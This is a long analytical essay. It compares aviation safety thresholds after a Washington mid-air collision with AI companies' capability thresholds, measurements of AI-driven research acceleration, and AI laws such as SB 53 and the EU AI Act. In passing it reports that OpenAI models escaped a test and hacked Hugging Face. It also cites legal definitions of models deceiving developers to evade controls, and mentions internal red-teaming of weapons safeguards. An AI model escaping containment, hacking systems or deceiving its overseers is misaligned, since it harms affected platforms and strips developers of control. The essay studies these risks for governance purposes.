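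The 85 encounters in the third row, about two a month, are harder to dismiss. If one of the aircraft had been a drone, each would have counted as a loss of well clear under the 2017 boundary, the later cylinder and the small-drone boundary. But both aircraft in each encounter had pilots on board, so none of those limits applied.

### Why the data triggered nothing

Much of the evidence was in databases that nobody used for this purpose. The last two rows come from a system that the FAA used mainly to study traffic efficiency, but that also held helicopter altitudes. Over 13 months, 260 of the 523 helicopters on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The FAA had not tracked either measure before the accident.

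Another FAA system, built to find dangerous encounters, calculates an index from the distance between two aircraft, their projected closest approach and how fast they are closing. It sends any encounter past a threshold to a reviewer. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it flagged 874 encounters around the airport. The reviewers classed none of them as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in that period. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and the rules allowed pilots to fly close to an airliner if they kept it in sight.

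The rate of TCAS instructions, one of the more familiar measures, could not pick up conflicts close to the runway because TCAS gives no instructions at low altitude. The rate for flights near the airport looked reassuring at 13.9 per 10,000, against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. The low-altitude setting had kept this rate down, and it also prevented TCAS from giving instructions on the night of the collision.

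The aircraft's operators knew even less. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor safety, and its battalion had no hazard reports about the Washington routes. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, reviewed its own pilots' reports and TCAS data but had no access to the FAA's records of how close aircraft had come to each other.

Controllers at the airport had seen the danger without any of these systems. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting little explanation of why the FAA had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark the riskiest places on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused because its specification reserved that term for hazards on the ground.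 The agency was supposed to review the chart every year but could not produce a record of having done so.

Measuring a precursor to accidents helps prevent them only if someone has to act on the measurement. The flagging threshold near Washington led to a review, but the FAA did not have to move a route or explain why it had not, however many encounters were flagged. FAA officials acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the warning signs. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of these encounters. That would let outsiders compare airports, which was difficult without a standard measure, but the recommendation does not include a rate at which the FAA would have to intervene.

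The FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB and just over six weeks after the collision.

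## 2023–2026: AI companies set capability thresholds and revise them

The FAA had no rule for responding to the close encounters that its software flagged near Washington. Since 2023, AI companies have tried to settle their responses in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which are their own policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. Under most frameworks, if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company must have stricter safeguards in place before going further.

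Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. For example, if a model could help someone create a biological weapon, the company had to add protections against misuse and theft of the model (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, describing levels 2 and 3 in detail and leaving level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

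OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and the Seoul commitments gave no outside body the power to reject them. Legislators in California, New York and the EU have since begun to require such frameworks.

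### Ability or harm

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers required safeguards. A risk threshold is a maximum acceptable probability of a stated harm. For weapons, the two are related roughly like this:

$$\text{extra attacks per year}=\underbrace{N}_{\text{people who try}}\times\underbrace{(p_1-p_0)}_{\text{what the model adds}}\times\underbrace{f}_{\text{chance that safeguards fail}}$$

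Here $p_0$ is a person's chance of success without the model and $p_1$ the chance with it. As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year would try, an unguarded model would raise each person's chance from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. The model then adds 0.009 attacks a year, or about one per 110 years. A capability threshold applies only to the middle term, while a risk threshold applies to the whole product.

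A capability threshold resembles the unmitigated risk at aviation's well-clear boundary, and a risk threshold resembles a target level of safety. Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds because a laboratory can test before release what a model adds, but nobody has a good estimate of $N$. The FAA, by contrast, knows fairly well how many hours aircraft fly.

A capability threshold still requires a risk judgment, because someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states a risk threshold without a number when it describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

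### "Significantly help" and "double the rate"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains both vague and numerical thresholds. One covers AI systems "with the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

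Another threshold covers AI research, and a company's models can cross it in two ways. First, they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". Second, the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, if research automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

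The links that turn a goal into a gate look like this for the two thresholds:

| Link | Help with weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep AI from making such attacks more likely | Keep AI progress from outrunning safeguards |
| Harmful event | "Catastrophic damages", with no figure for deaths or cost | Other severe threats developing very quickly |
| Measurable quantity | Not stated | Rate of progress in overall capability, or the cost of replacing research staff |
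| Test conditions | The user's education | A baseline of at least three model generations without much help from AI |
| Number | None | 2 for the rate, 5 for the cost |
| Evidence | Knowledge tests and laboratory trials | Internal test scores, staff surveys and forecasts |
| Authority that can say no | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |

"Significantly" could mean that a novice finishes in half the time, or that the share of novices who succeed rises from one in twenty to one in ten. Two honest laboratories could therefore get the same result from the same trial and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

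An outside laboratory could run the trial by giving one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary tools, then comparing how far each got with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work. The trial would take months and require the developer's cooperation. Checking the AI-research number would require much more cooperation, because the relevant models, staff and test scores are inside the company.

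Anthropic has made another of its weapons thresholds more precise. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons also depended on whether a model could "significantly help" an attacker. Since May 2026 it has depended on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be hundreds. The comparison is with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023, so testers have a task and a fixed baseline. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, Mowshowitz calls expert substitution a reasonable primary scenario but worries that the new wording ignores other routes to a weapon.

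OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks have the same mixture. One threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 version is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Its highest level for AI research includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version has a level at which a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's threshold for faster progress is therefore a twofold speedup, while OpenAI's is fivefold. RTCA's committee negotiated a common number for drones, but nobody has done so for these AI thresholds.

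### Why doubling means 81

Anthropic explains its doubling with an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in scale. Double the rate of progress means two such years in one:

$$(3\times 3)^2 = 81$$

If computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to make up the rest. That is equivalent to three years of algorithmic progress at a threefold improvement per year, since $3^3=27$.

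Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Finding improvements takes experiments as well as people, so under a simple economic model that weights the two equally, the researchers' labour has to be worth four to nine times as much, the square of the algorithmic speedup. Cotra guesses that this rises to about ten times after some months, once the easier ideas are used up. These figures are very uncertain, but they show that the labour required depends heavily on which quantity doubles.

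Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. A model would cross the threshold far sooner under the second reading. Anthropic chose the first reading in April 2026.

In July, Anthropic addressed another case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other factors slow it down. It decided that this would not count, since the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Although the policy had included a number all along, the company had to clarify twice in five months what that number measured.

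### "Far more ambiguous than we anticipated"

Those clarifications followed a larger retreat in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and said it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

Biology was its main example. The models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing a knowledge test does not show that a model would help a novice in a laboratory, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by the time it finished. The company had switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as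 a precaution, without knowing whether a model had crossed the threshold, but it could not use the same uncertain evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act.

The AI-research threshold had similar problems. Anthropic (2026) wrote that concluding Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the company's February risk report and found that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

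The rewritten policy has three main parts. The first is a table that lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The second part is a roadmap of public goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The third is a risk report every three to six months, which outsiders must review in some circumstances.

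Some of the goals are easier to check than the thresholds. Anthropic aimed to build an in-house method for breaking its own weapons safeguards that would find as much as all the participants in its public bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the new system with its bounties from April to September. The goal specified a comparison and a date, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

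### Marginal risk

Anthropic gave up the unilateral commitment because, it argued, the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. This reasoning leads to an argument from marginal risk, which holds that a company's own systems add little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose.

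The argument can be correct, because withholding a model protects few people if anyone can already download an equally capable one without safeguards. But the baseline moves with every release. Suppose that ten successive releases each raise the current risk by 10%. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, yet the total risk grows to $1.1^{10}\approx2.6$ times its starting level. Comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the 2023 models in the novel-weapons threshold, would show the whole increase.

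Under version 3.4, if Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve the report. These conditions don't cap the total risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a related clause that lets it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

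Anthropic kept two commitments to delay development and deployment if necessary, both for models that cross the AI-research threshold. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and it requires Anthropic to at least match their precautions. The policy contains no commitment to delay if a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown, although safety frameworks were supposed to prevent that kind of race. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

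### The critics and the company's answer

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks shortly before the rewrite. Its 65 criteria, based on risk management in older safety-critical industries, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any companies stated a numerical tolerance for risk or a level of capability at which they would stop development.

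These scores are based on written policies, so a company could raise its score by improving its policy without changing its practices, and a careful company with a sparse policy would score badly. The missing risk tolerance matters more than the total scores, because without it nobody can say whether a given set of safeguards is sufficient.

Mowshowitz doubts that companies will keep to what they have written, and expects a company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Anthropic's record gives this some support. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer its policy called for. That month it published a new version of the policy, which extended the testing interval to six months and dropped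 the buffer.

Anthropic's reasons were plausible. Short intervals had led to rushed testing, and nobody could predict capabilities well enough to justify a particular buffer. The company also judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. But Anthropic loosened both rules after failing to meet them, and its own employees proposed the change.

Anthropic defended the change in February 2026 by arguing that it could have kept its higher safety levels and defined them so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Some of the measures it had in mind may be impossible for one company. It cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about such limits is better than keeping commitments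 that a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and points out that the new roadmaps and risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

GovAI is probably right on both counts. Self-reporting has already revealed some embarrassing facts. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But most of what replaced the old commitment is disclosure, which does not stop a company from deploying a model.

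### Crossing a threshold of two

The doubling threshold had its first real test in autumn 2026. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and called it plausible that the speed-up did exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

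METR had also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It conducted about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR fitted a trend to Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks, and compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) lists two earlier estimates from Anthropic's model documentation.

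| Estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 documentation, about late September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, later Claude Haiku documentation | About 1.7 |
| METR, from figures in the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR, Anthropic's models to October | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
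| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |

The policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be that it has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic uses the central estimate, 1.9 is just under the threshold. If it must treat the threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule that out, it crossed by a wide margin. If it needs proof, the lower end of the range, 1.5, is well below the threshold. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the same report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

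On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a prospectus for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had stated that this model did not meet the threshold.

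Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already months old. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

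Crossing the threshold triggered the plans in Anthropic's column of the table, such as security research, central records of all critical development work and tests of its models' behaviour. It did not require the company to stop anything. External review also becomes compulsory for any heavily redacted risk report on such models.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and asks for legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. A pause in general release does not by itself keep a company from using its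 newest models in its own research, and the threshold concerns that internal use.

### Would earlier numbers have been better?

There is a good case that precise thresholds set in 2023 would have measured the wrong thing. Anthropic's first policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had been testing for, did not require those safeguards, and it reduced the threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more tests. A pass mark on biology questions would have become outdated too, because models soon passed most of the quick tests while it remained unclear how dangerous those models were. A law based on either threshold would have restricted models for a poor reason and might have missed the dangerous ones.

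RTCA's drone committee also used an inadequate measure at first for its cutoff on suggesting climbs and descents, but replaced it with a better formula that engineers could test in the same simulator. When Anthropic's specific tests and buffers failed, the company replaced them with a requirement to make a strong argument, and it still judges whether the argument is strong enough.

The arguments against setting precise numbers early are therefore better reasons to make the numbers easy to revise than to have none, because even a provisional number shows when a company changes its mind. Anthropic wrote in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for AI research, which would trigger lighter precautions, but it did not set any in that version.

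## 2024–2026: thresholds in AI law and standards, and who writes them

AI laws mostly set thresholds for training compute, developer revenue and accident-reporting deadlines, while company safety frameworks set them for model capabilities. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of $10^{26}$.

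An operation is one addition or multiplication. Engineers usually estimate the total as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 200 billion such values and 15 trillion word fragments takes about $1.8\times10^{25}$ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

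### What each number triggers

The Californian figures in the table come from an unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The New York figures come from The Paypers' summary of the RAISE Act, *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Number | Law | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ training operations | EU AI Act | The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents |
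| $10^{26}$ training operations | SB 53 | The developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| $500 million in annual revenue | SB 53, for developers also above $10^{26}$ | The developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise its risk assessments |
| $500 million in annual revenue | RAISE Act | The developer must publish a safety framework |
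| 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | SB 53 | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident |
| 72 hours | RAISE Act | The same |
| $1 million | SB 53, per violation; RAISE Act, first violation | Largest fine |
| €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | EU AI Act | Largest fine for the developer of a general-purpose model |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

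The American fines are small for companies of this size. A million-dollar fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin. The law's penalty clause covers only developers above that revenue threshold, so a smaller company that trains a very large model must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

SB 53 comes closest to a safety number in its definition of "catastrophic risk", a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition gives the size of the harm but no probability, so it isn't a risk threshold. One developer could treat a yearly chance of one in a thousand as immaterial, while another could count one in a million as material.

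SB 53 also leaves the capability thresholds to the developers. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses them, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. This gives voluntary company policies some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague, because they are less likely to be caught breaching a threshold that nobody can measure. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

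The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which they choose themselves, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three American laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the four laws sets a permitted failure rate for AI systems.

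### How a compute threshold goes stale

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to aim for ones that developers can apply before training starts, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Computing power does well on the first two, which is a good reason to start with it. A test score is available only after the developer has paid to train the model.

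Outside verification is harder because laboratories usually keep their training figures secret. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some models that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models were well below $10^{26}$, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

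backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models being above the threshold. One such model makes its developer a "frontier developer", but many of the duties apply model by model. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Its whistleblower protections are wider, so an employee could be protected for reporting a danger that the company itself isn't required to disclose.

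Better algorithms are the main reason the threshold ages. If they become $g$ times as efficient each year, the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold in

$$t=\frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}\text{ years}.$$

If efficiency improves threefold a year, as in Anthropic's worked example, the computation needed to match a given model falls tenfold in 2.1 years. A model that needed $10^{26}$ operations when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 could then be matched with $10^{25}$ by late 2027.

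As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford large training runs, and the threshold will also catch some models that are unremarkable by then. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, raised this objection to a draft federal bill that uses $10^{25}$. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Lowering the threshold to catch more of the efficient models would also catch more of the ordinary ones.

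Anthropic has recommended the lower figure since June 2026. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also said that the rules had not covered an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied on $10^{26}$ alone. In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the platform, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

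A lower computing-power threshold might not have been enough, because a break-in that injures nobody could fall outside all four kinds of critical safety incident that SB 53 recognises. Two require a death or an injury, and a third requires harm large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

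The threshold is easier to revise in Europe, where the Commission can amend it without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology can only make recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature has to pass any change.

Some researchers at the AI companies are looking for a better quantity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training:

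$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word fragment $x_t$ that came next, and $T$ is the number of fragments. A model that typically gives the right fragment a one-in-ten chance has a loss of 2.3. Better algorithms lower the loss, so it reflects progress that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan notes that the loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly as agents.

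### Europe's code and its late standards

The AI Act leaves much of its detail to other documents. The main document for the largest general-purpose models is a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand participants could comment. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

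Under that chapter, a developer must write down its "systemic risk acceptance criteria" for deciding when a severe risk is low enough to go ahead. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define measurable tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to determine whether the risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable.

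This is the closest thing to a gate in the European rules. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers, including by having a model withdrawn. But the code sets no maximum probability for any of the four risks, and two developers can set their tier boundaries at different levels.

The code covers agents through the models they run on. When developers assess a model's risks, they must consider its ability to use tools and act on its own. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model, without substantially changing the model, generally has no duties under the code, even though it decides which accounts the agent can use and which actions need a person's approval.

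High-risk systems depend on a different set of documents, the harmonised standards. A developer that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards on ten topics, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The organisations missed the deadline at the end of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, including giving the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

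Agents are not among the ten topics. A standard on accuracy or human oversight could still apply to an agent used for hiring, but a general-purpose agent that manages someone's email would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

### The American agent initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a programme for AI agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which NIST released on 17 February 2026, sets out three lines of work: "industry-led" standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST wants people to adopt agents with confidence, and also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

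The launch came with two requests for comment, one on agent security and one on how agents should prove their identity and permissions. NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to adoption in particular industries. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will produce voluntary guidelines to inform industry-written standards, as well as security evaluations that customers could use to compare products.

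Identity and permissions matter for safety. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whatever its error rate. But neither document proposes a rate of harmful actions, a test agents must pass, or a body that could keep a failing agent off the market. NIST also lacks the power over AI agents that the FAA has over equipment built to RTCA's standards.

### How SB 53 lost its audits

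Industry influence is easiest to document in California, because the legislature keeps each version of a bill. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts whose advice led to SB 53, a less strict bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made after the committee first approved the bill. The earlier casualty figure comes from the committee's analysis of the July version.

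| | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change which developers are covered | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature |

The committee wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, would support it only with amendments. Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the law.

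Four of the five changes favoured developers. The exception was the lower casualty figure, which made smaller disasters count. This is strong evidence of influence but weaker evidence of capture, because the governor had already vetoed one bill and its successor may have needed concessions to become law. Dropping the audits is the hardest change to defend as a necessary concession, because they would not have started until 2030, a delay meant to allow time for the number of auditors to grow.

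Since then the state has moved back towards the stricter version. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. In November the state published recommendations for state-set baseline standards, compulsory independent testing and the power to order emergency shutdowns. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) accuses the federal government of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. SB 53 also lets companies write their own thresholds, which the new recommendations would change.

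### Who was in the room in Europe

In 2022, while lobbying on the AI Act, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. The journalist Billy Perrigo published the paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). The final Act doesn't treat general-purpose models as automatically high-risk, but it sets separate duties for them, including duties tied to the $10^{25}$ threshold.

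Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 percent of the standards committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. The count shows who had the time to attend, but not who won any particular argument, and national standards bodies cast the formal votes. Handing delayed drafts to small groups makes this imbalance more serious, because a consumer organisation with one expert can't follow every group.

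In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the same group and the German organisation LobbyControl reported that the companies developing the models had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting of the code of practice. Most other participants did not have such workshops. Meeting the companies that will have to follow a rule is reasonable, and the chairs kept control of the text. The unequal access would have mattered less if the chairs had published the companies' requests and said which ones they accepted.

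Influence can also come through careers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a thirteen-author Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out laws like SB 53, is unusually open about this. Its contributor list discloses that one author is now at Anthropic and one adviser is now at OpenAI, and that both finished their work on the report before moving. Another author has joined the California office that receives incident reports. None of this shows that anyone changed a recommendation, but few people understand both the technology and the law, and they move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them.

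### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

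These figures are nearly the same as those in SB 53, but there they define the risks a developer has to manage and write about, while in the draft they define what the government has to prove before it can intervene. In aviation the manufacturer has to prove its case first, but under the draft a model could be released unless officials showed that a disaster was imminent.

The draft also leaves out the probability. Suppose a model has a one percent chance per year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. The harm is twenty times the casualty figure, and the expected toll is ten deaths a year. Nobody could tell from these numbers alone whether a court would call that risk "imminent".

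Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each laboratory periodically. The laboratory could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but a laboratory may still choose not to rehire an evaluator who reports problems. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have 72 hours to report it.

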